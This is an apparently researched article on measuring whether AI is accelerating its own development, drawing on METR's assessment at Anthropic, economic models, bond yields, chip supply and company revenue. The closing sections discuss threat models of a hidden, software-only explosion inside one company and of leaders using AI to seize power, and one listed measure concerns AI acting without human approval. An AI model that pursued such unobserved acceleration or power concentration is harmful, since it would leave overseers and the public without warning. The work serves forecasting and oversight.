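In a capability-driven explosion, people's share of research work would shrink faster than before, while the cost of tasks AI could already do would fall at its usual rate. Measuring this requires a list of research tasks. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its work on developing models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI has automated it. Anthropic has published only the overall shares. If Anthropic kept updating the weights, automation could look slower than it was, because staff spend no time on a task once AI takes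 it over completely, and the task would drop out of the count.

For chips and factories, the speed of building is a better sign than the amount built, because doubling the money spent on chip factories produces more of them with or without AI. If each factory took one year to build instead of three, and needed fewer workers, AI and robots would probably be doing part of the work.

In an economy-driven explosion, investment rises before output, because companies have to pay for chips and power stations before using them. A high investment share is therefore an early but weak sign. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns that the trillion dollars the largest technology companies are investing in AI may pay off only if productivity nearly triples.

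### Two ambiguous cases

Suppose a new model scores 15 points higher than its predecessor on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The jump could come from more compute, better algorithms or tuning to the tests. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that ten times as much training compute would raise the score by 15 points. If the developer used only three times as much, compute would explain about seven points, and the other eight would correspond to algorithms a little over three times as efficient. That efficiency gain would be normal over a year but striking over four months.

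This method counts any progress that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, much as economists measure productivity. Any error in the compute figure therefore changes the estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues say that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain. Tuning a model or letting it reason for longer during the test would also look like algorithmic progress.

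*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains how test scores can mislead. Some tests use public material that may have leaked into the training data. Results also depend on the software that lets the model use tools, and a test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. New, private tests can help detect whether a company has tuned its model to the familiar ones. If the model does much better on the familiar tests but hardly better on new ones of the same kind, the company has probably trained for the tests. If it also does better on the new ones, and needs less compute to reach old scores, better algorithms are the more likely explanation.

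Better algorithms still wouldn't prove that a feedback loop was running, because human researchers may have found them. It would help to know how much of the work AI did and whether the next model brought a similar gain with no more staff or compute. If the gains came only from work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, they might be a temporary spurt of the kind Cunningham and colleagues expect.

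If spending on data centres doubled in a year and electricity use rose with it, this could be the start of an economy-driven explosion or a boom that investors were funding in the hope of future profits. It could also be a side effect of a software-driven explosion, if a company's AI researchers had become so productive that it wanted many more chips for them.

If an AI company used most of its new chips to run AI for its own research, the demand for chips would be coming from inside the company, which would point to a software-driven explosion. The source of the money would help to distinguish an economic loop from an investment boom. In an economic loop, customers pay for AI because it does useful work, and output per worker rises in the industries that buy it. But Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than customers, fund most of the AI companies' spending. Gains in output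 could also take years to appear in the statistics, and until then the loop and the boom could look the same.

### The lists that researchers have drawn up

In their proposals for what companies should report, Chan, Winter and colleagues separate evidence about whether a software-driven explosion is possible from evidence that one has started. The returns to research and the severity of bottlenecks bear on whether an explosion is likely. The share of research that AI does and the pace of algorithmic progress would help to detect the start of one.

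*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a forum post from January 2026, is mostly about likelihood. It grades possible findings by how much they would support a software-driven explosion:

| Strength | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strong | Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit. A good randomised trial shows that gains from research labour compound. Universities or Chinese companies with few chips keep making large contributions. Methods developed in small experiments work at large scale. |
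| Medium | Companies with less compute than their competitors keep making up for it with talent. |
| Weak | AI coding brings large productivity gains. Start-ups grow much faster than before. Mathematical theory proves especially useful for AI research. |

Progress during a chip shortage is the most practical of the strong tests, because a shortage would hold compute nearly fixed without an experiment. The contributions of groups with few chips are harder to judge, because the leading companies may already have made the same discoveries in private. Coding gains are among the weaker signs, because the post expects research taste to be the main constraint once AI does all the research.

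A commenter on the post doubted that early observations are very informative. A software-driven explosion might depend on some mental ability that people can hardly increase but AI can, such as learning from very few experiments. The returns to human research would then be weak evidence of what happens once AI starts to increase that ability. If one generation of AI failed to start an explosion, the next still might. The post's author replied that early AI workforces may resemble large human ones, so low returns today would at least make the first stage of an explosion less likely. Both points seem right, so low returns are evidence against an explosion starting soon but can't rule out a later one.

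Cunningham and colleagues list the data that AI companies could publish about each quantity in their model. They consider three gaps in the data the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research budgets divide between people, data and different uses of compute, and how much AI contributes directly to research, such as its share of technical advances. They found no data on how much companies spend on running AI to do research.

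This missing figure could considerably change the estimated returns to research. If a company divides its budget efficiently, total research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending. Suppose compute for running AI researchers grows tenfold in a year while every other input triples. Research effort then grows about 3.2-fold if running AI researchers takes 5% of the budget, and about 4.3-fold if it takes 30%. If efficiency triples that year, the estimated returns to research would be about 0.95 with the 5% share and 0.75 with the 30% share.

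Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how well people still oversee it. Several suggest what automation would look like inside a company:

- The number of human researchers falls.
- A growing share of compute goes to running AI for internal work.
- Compute takes a larger share of research spending than before.
- Companies let AI take more significant actions without human approval.
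- The compute needed for a given result falls by large amounts year after year.

Most of these measures could change for other reasons. A company may cut staff because it is short of money, and compute takes a larger share of spending if chips become more expensive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together. Only the last measure directly tracks the pace of AI progress. The others could all change without research speeding up, for example if AI replaced people and did their work at the same speed for less money.

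The lists also don't include thresholds for alarm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Chan, Padarath and colleagues nor the companies that publish similar figures have specified how much automation is too much.

Tadepalli's simulations suggest measuring efficiency progress first, since it accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software-driven explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The growth of research staff accounts for another 11% of the uncertainty, and no other single input accounts for more than 2%.

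But the simulations leave out compute for experiments, so even a perfect measure of efficiency might not settle the question. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that targeted experiments are the best way to make progress.

### What no measurement can settle

Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the equation behind the growth. Suppose the rate of progress has equalled A² at every level of A so far. If that continued forever, A would reach infinity by a fixed date. If the rate instead became proportional to A at some higher level, growth would become exponential. The data would be identical in both cases until A reached that level. A loop that seems to be fading can also pick up later.

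Ord treats signs that the loop is strong enough to accelerate as limited evidence that an explosion is coming, and signs that it is too weak as limited evidence against one. He would also look at whether the loop is getting stronger, and at how far and how quickly generation times can fall. But small differences near the threshold lead to very different outcomes, and the available measurements are rough. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns, for example, lies almost exactly on the threshold.

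Growth rates can also rise without leading to a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in the first year but never become infinite.

These limits are less serious for anyone who mainly wants to know about the next year or two. A 310-fold rise would matter a great deal whether or not a singularity followed, and a company could observe a fivefold speed-up without knowing the equation behind it. Choosing what to measure is a more practical problem, because changes in growth are harder to interpret for capability indices than for quantities with natural units, such as chips, months of development and the compute needed for a fixed task.

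### The time horizon as a warning sign

METR's time horizon is measured in a natural unit, hours of human work, but Ord thinks it is probably the wrong tool for detecting an explosion. He compares it to the average time a machine runs between failures. If a model has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of a task, its horizon, the task length it has a 50% chance of completing, is about 6.6 hours. If the chance of failing falls to 1%, the horizon rises to 69 hours, and at 0.1% it is 693 hours. Over the same range, the model's success rate on one-hour tasks rises only from 90% to 99.9%.

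If the failure rate fell by the same amount every month, it would reach zero on a definite date, and the time horizon would go to infinity as it did. The graph would look like an intelligence explosion even though reliability had improved at a constant pace. An infinite horizon would mean only that the model never failed at the kinds of tasks in METR's collection. The model could still be poor at learning from few examples, learning on the job or having original ideas.

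According to Ord, METR's tasks only go up to 16 hours of human work, and METR says the current version can't estimate longer horizons.

The time horizon is also a poor guide to which form of explosion is under way, because it rises with more training compute as well as with better software. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing its exact growth rate would remove almost none of the uncertainty about a software-driven explosion. It is still a useful sign that AI can handle longer pieces of work. If it suddenly began to rise faster, that would be a good reason to check whether AI was also doing more of the research and whether development cycles were getting shorter.

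### Interest rates as a market signal

Bond prices could show what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post, and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect AI to transform the world soon. People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to be much richer, and no reason to save if they expect AI to kill them. Either way, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

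A standard formula expresses the idea:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ · expected growth of consumption + yearly chance of catastrophe

Here γ (gamma) measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If γ is 1, expecting growth to be five percentage points higher raises the rate by five points. In the model of *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates settle at about 35% once AI has raised growth to 30% a year, and expectations alone can raise them well before that.

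When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued for the first explanation, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with artificial general intelligence within 20 years. But a one-year rate mostly reflects expectations for the next year. The 30-year rate of 1.6% was more relevant, and it supports the paper's conclusion only if investors had assessed AI correctly.

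Critics doubt that interest rates would have to rise. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker points out that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar could buy something wonderful in ten years, people might save more now, and rates would fall. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) note in *Pricing Transformative AI* that news raising expected growth can also make the future more uncertain, so people may save more as a precaution. They also show that, in their model, a catastrophe and a world of unlimited abundance have exactly the same effect on bond prices, because savings lose their value in both.

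Andrews and Farboodi also studied how American bonds responded to major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points around a release and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. They interpreted this as a sign that the releases had led investors to expect slower growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), a later version of the study, covers 30 releases up to December 2025. Yields fell mostly around the releases that forecasters saw as good news about the pace of AI progress, which makes simple disappointment with AI a less natural explanation. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean pessimism about growth. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* suggests that AI could lower rates through precautionary saving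 and hopes of healthier government finances. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields move in opposite directions after the release of open and closed models, so the two effects could partly cancel out in the overall figures.

By August 2026, real yields in the major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. A JPMorgan strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) thinks investors may expect an AI-driven productivity boom. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the rise to government budget deficits instead.

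In November, AI shares fell sharply as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. If AI investment had been driving yields up, yields should have fallen too, but Brooks reports in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that they hardly moved. This is some evidence for his view, though it covers only one week. If good news about AI lowers yields, as Andrews and Farboodi found, bad news might raise them and hide the effect of weaker demand for loans.

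Interest rates are a weak sign of an explosion, and economists don't agree on which way an explosion would move them. A large rise would be more informative if output growth and AI investment were also rising while deficits were stable. Even then, it would not distinguish a software-driven explosion from an economy-driven one, since investors who expected either could push rates up years before it happened.

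## Do the measurements show any of these loops at work?

By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that a software loop was operating inside one company, Anthropic, and speeding up its progress. No measurement showed that this loop, or any other, could keep accelerating by itself. Spending on AI and the supply of chips were growing very quickly, but mostly because people were investing more.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

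The most important evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude during the work.

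METR's published case relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR had scores for both public and unreleased models, but it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR could date a model from the day most employees could use it, which matters because a model can contribute to research long before the public sees it.

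| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. If the figure were 1.1, there would be hardly any speed-up to explain. METR considers two explanations for the figure of 1.4: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

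A comment in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. On Epoch's original index, 15 points is the gain from ten times as much training compute. If the two indices have similar scales, Anthropic's progress sped up from roughly one order of magnitude of effective compute a year, the normal pace in Davidson and colleagues, to almost two.

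METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project used the same figure in its November forecast.

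Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's team was not unanimous about the overall conclusion either.

Outsiders can't check the judgement properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are among the most useful evidence on whether a software explosion is possible. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have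 to take this finding on trust.

### Other explanations for the faster trend

The scores of unreleased models make it much less plausible that the change was a single jump. Including the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was one large step and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

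The data may still reflect both a jump and a faster trend. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that it fit the data quite well. The speed-up would then be real but smaller than METR's main figure. METR also mentions that Anthropic may have made unusually slow progress before October 2025, which would make the speed-up look too large.

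The most serious alternative explanation is that Anthropic adopted a new training method later than OpenAI. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), posted after METR's assessment, points out that the 2024 speed-up in Epoch's index, which coincided with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then, but had one of about the same size in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up.

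This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but not its view that AI now accounts for most of the faster pace, though METR's reasons for the latter are redacted. Measurements of future models should help to decide between the two explanations. If Anthropic was only catching up on a training method, its trend should stay about as steep as it is now, or flatten as the gains run out. If AI research labour is the main cause, the trend could steepen as that labour improves, though harder problems might offset that improvement.

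Scores may become less useful for detecting these loops just when they matter most. METR reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already get nearly everything right. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's later update on public models, also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

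### From doubled progress to a tenfold gain in labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in four steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. **AI has roughly doubled progress in capability.** This takes METR's central estimate and attributes nearly all of the speed-up to AI.
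2. **Better algorithms provided all of the extra progress.** Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
3. **Labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms.** In this simple model σ is 1 and labour's weight is one half, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. This gives 4 to 9 times as much labour.
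4. **Ideas get harder to find.** Several months of faster progress have used up easy improvements sooner than usual, so keeping up the pace takes more labour than reaching it did. Cotra settles on about tenfold, and says that much more or much less is plausible.

The tenfold gain is in speed, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day, so it is worth more than hiring ten times as many people.

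The second step is reasonable. Davidson and colleagues attribute fourfold annual growth in effective compute to hardware and threefold to algorithms. With that split, algorithms would have to improve 3.3 times as fast. The third step affects the answer much more, because estimates of labour's weight range from about a third, based on salaries, to nearly 0.8, based on interviews. The table shows the labour gain required before the fourth step, assuming that algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally to progress.

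| Speed-up in overall progress due to AI | Labour's weight one third | One half | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4.1 times | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.7 times | 14 times | 5.8 times | 3.0 times |
| 2 times | 27 times | 9 times | 3.9 times |

The fourth step could also be larger than Cotra allows. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples in a year but has improved 2.5 times as fast for three months, it is about 1.5 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1, further progress takes 1.5 times as much research input. With compute unchanged, that requires 2.25 times as much labour, which would raise a range of 4 to 9 to one of 9 to 20. A smaller β would reduce the effect.

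In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees reported a similar number, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a METR trial from early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do now, but the result is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

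### What Anthropic's code output implies

The amount of code Anthropic's staff produce gives a lower estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) works out what this implies for research, in an analysis for METR that some colleagues disagree with.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code therefore makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

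The answer hardly changes with how well coding can replace other work, as measured again by σ:

| σ between coding and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If coding can't easily replace other work, researchers should spend less time on it as it gets faster. An eightfold rise in code then implies an enormous speed-up per hour of coding, which frees a lot of time for other work. If coding can replace other work, researchers should spend more time on it, so a smaller speed-up explains the same rise in code. The two effects almost cancel out when the amount of code rises eightfold. The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may write more code than they should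 because coding has become more fun.

Kwa's other adjustments mostly lower the estimate. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain is between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's early trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. A middle value of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the gain to about 2. Researchers may also be writing tools that they wouldn't have written by hand. But if AI made the rest of their work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

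On Cotra's assumptions, a 2.5-fold gain in labour would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Timing may explain part of the difference from METR's result, since Kwa's figure is for the spring and METR's is for October. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to eight times.

But faster coding alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gain. In Kwa's simplest model, a gain that large would require 100 times as much code. If code output had reached 20 times its old level by October, AI would also have to speed up all other research tasks fivefold, including deciding what to try and interpreting the results. That is hard to believe given METR's finding that AI helps mainly as an assistant.

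Kwa's and METR's results are easier to reconcile if labour matters more than Cotra assumes. With a weight of 0.8 on labour, a threefold gain in labour is enough to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If labour does matter that much, a shortage of compute is less likely to prevent a software explosion. But the two results would also fit if METR's true figure were nearer 1.3, or if AI had caused less of the speed-up than METR thinks, so we can't tell from them how much experiments hold research back.

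### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

In September, before METR's assessment came out, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough test of whether the software loop could sustain its own acceleration. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5

The last number is how much the Epoch Capabilities Index rises for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The economists set the returns to research at 1, their estimate from recent data on AI companies. The product is then above 1 only if each point on the index adds at least 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

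The economists estimated that engineers' productivity had actually risen by about 9% for each point gained in model score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that their productivity had risen fourfold, and spreading that gain over the 16 points gives the 9% figure. The economists thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, so the loop seemed to be well below the threshold.

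METR's finding narrows the gap but doesn't clearly close it. To average 15% a point, research effort would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points. Cotra does estimate a tenfold gain, but only in labour. If labour's weight is one half, total research effort rises only about threefold, or about 7% a point. The true figure would be lower still, because Anthropic's models had gained more points by October. The same weighting reduces the economists' 9% to about 4%, so the loop may have strengthened but stayed below the threshold.

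The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list a faster estimate of algorithmic progress, which would put the returns to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. The loop could then be close to sustaining itself. An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the gain per point has changed recently, and the economists expect it to be rising.

METR measured a speed-up, which is not necessarily self-sustaining. Anthropic kept hiring and adding chips throughout the period. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause, but progress might still have slowed if staff and compute had stopped growing. In Davidson and Houlden's model, even a loop that eventually fades can more than double the pace at first.

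The shape of the trend would be more informative than its average speed. To look for acceleration in AI capabilities, Epoch AI compares several shapes, including a straight line, a line with one break and curves that keep getting steeper. METR's main figure compares the speed before October 2025 with the speed afterwards, so it can't show whether progress was still accelerating in October 2026. There are too few models since October 2025 to say much about this.

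Cotra's warning that superintelligence could follow within a year depends on the acceleration compounding. The calibration suggests that it might not compound, but the margin of error is too large for this to be reassuring. The evidence so far shows that a software loop is operating and has probably sped up progress, but not that the loop is self-sustaining.

### Is AI taking over more kinds of research?

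AI can clearly do longer and more varied tasks than before, as a capability-driven explosion would require. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic cites a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later.

The hardest parts of the work still depend on people. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. METR found in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. The trend may not hold, because the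 last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, it would be evidence that AI has a wide range of abilities. In Tadepalli's model, AI that can do half of all research tasks can't raise output more than 5.9-fold, no matter how many copies run. A tenfold gain requires AI to do at least about 60% of the tasks. The 2.5-fold gain that Kwa estimates would require a much smaller share.

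AI's widening abilities are therefore contributing to the software loop. Nobody has published a series of measurements showing whether people's share of research is shrinking faster than before, so there is no evidence yet that this part of the loop is accelerating.

### Falling prices

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

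Cheaper AI means more research labour for the same money, so falling prices could reflect the efficiency gains that a software explosion needs. Putting a 13-fold annual improvement directly into Tadepalli's formula would give efficiency returns of almost 3, far above the threshold of 1. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Tadepalli's own price-based figure, which allows for cheaper hardware, is only 3.2-fold a year.

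A steady 13-fold fall would not be an acceleration either. To show that AI was making prices fall faster, Epoch would have to find that the rate of decline rose after AI took over more of the research, and that cheaper hardware and price competition didn't explain the increase. Prices are consistent with a working software loop but add little to METR's evidence.

### Chips and factories

The world's stock of AI chips is also growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though estimates for models since 2024 are scarce. AI only recently became useful to chip designers, so it can't have caused growth that has been this fast for so long.

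AI helped design OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, so one link in the chip technology loop exists. But too few of these chips will be in use this year to contribute much to the growth of the chip stock. The loop has begun to operate on a small scale, and there is no sign that it is accelerating.

There is even less evidence of a loop through chip production. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites the market researcher IDC, which says supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of all available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14% each.

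AI companies are outbidding phone and computer makers for a limited supply of chips. If AI and robots were greatly shortening the time needed to build factories, supply should be catching up with demand. The shortage shows that demand for AI is strong and that chipmaking still limits how fast companies can meet it. Outbidding other buyers can't sustain growth for long, because a buyer that already has half of the supply can at most double its share.

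Getting permission to build is a further limit in some places. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. For a full-stack explosion, the evidence so far shows neither a working loop nor an acceleration.

### Revenue, investment and the wider economy

The small version of the economic loop, in which AI companies spend their rising revenue on chips and research, is already operating. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

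Much of this apparent acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company starts with $90 of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with $10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. The total would show a lasting acceleration only if Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year after becoming the larger company.

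More recent figures for OpenAI are weaker. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. In the third quarter, it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Revenue therefore covered slightly less than half of its costs.

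Investors are also paying for much of the rest of the industry's growth. Anthropic offered about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Companies can use this money to buy chips whether or not AI has made the economy more productive.

AI's effects on the wider economy remain small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Another study found that chatbots are worth far more to their users than the companies earn from them. Output statistics may therefore miss some of the benefit, but the part that users don't pay for gives the companies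 no revenue to spend on chips.

The evidence from employment is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed jobs, but found no discernible fall in total employment.

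Even large job losses would not by themselves show an economy-driven explosion. A company that replaces workers with AI and produces the same amount has lower costs, but the economy has more to invest only if the displaced workers do other useful work or the savings pay for new production. Evidence of an economy-driven explosion would be faster growth in output that pays for more AI. The surveys don't show this, and executives don't expect it soon. The loop is working within AI companies, with heavy funding from investors, but there is no evidence yet of a working loop or an acceleration across the whole economy.

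## How much warning would outsiders have?

An explosion that needed new chip factories would probably give the public years of warning. One that ran on software alone might give none, because a single company could carry it out on chips it already has. Most of what the public knows about the recent speed-up at Anthropic comes from an evaluator the company invited in and from documents it had to file before selling shares.

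### More parties, more witnesses

Davidson and colleagues describe who would control three of the forms and where each would probably happen. The table's last row and last column add to their account.

| Form | Who would control it | Countries most likely involved | Who else could see signs of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-driven | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | The United States | The company's staff, and perhaps its cloud provider |
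| AI-technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Chip designers, foundries and toolmakers |
| Full-stack | Those owners, chip suppliers, and much of mining, construction and energy | The same countries, China, the Gulf states and many others | Builders, power companies, local authorities, anyone with satellite images |
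| Economy-driven | No single group | Most large economies | Customers, workers and statistical offices |

A software-driven explosion is the form that outsiders are least likely to notice, and it could also concentrate power the most. It is most likely to happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and most of the leading developers. The company with the most chips and the best algorithms would progress fastest. If its lead grew large enough, power could end up in one country or even one company, whose leaders might use AI to stage a coup.

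A company that needs new chips has to reveal parts of the effort to suppliers. Each supplier sees only its own part and usually has to keep it confidential, so suppliers may know about the effort long before the public does. For example, the design of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip went to the factory in late 2025, about half a year before OpenAI unveiled it.

Chip factories and power stations are much harder to hide. Davidson and colleagues think a full-stack explosion might favour countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, and perhaps authoritarian governments, which can invest a larger share of national income. Such governments may publish unreliable statistics, but they can't conceal thousands of construction sites.

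An economy-driven explosion would eventually show up in output, employment and electricity use. Official figures arrive weeks or months late, but if the feedback loop takes years to build up, outsiders would still have time to read them.

These visible signs give no warning of a software-driven explosion that happens before they appear. In the rapid scenario, AI is already far beyond human ability when the building boom starts.

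### What a company can keep to itself

Chan and colleagues point out that AI could take over much of a company's research without outsiders noticing, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. The delay before release varies. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers Claude Mythos 5 and a system identified only as "Model 2", and has a section on unreleased models.

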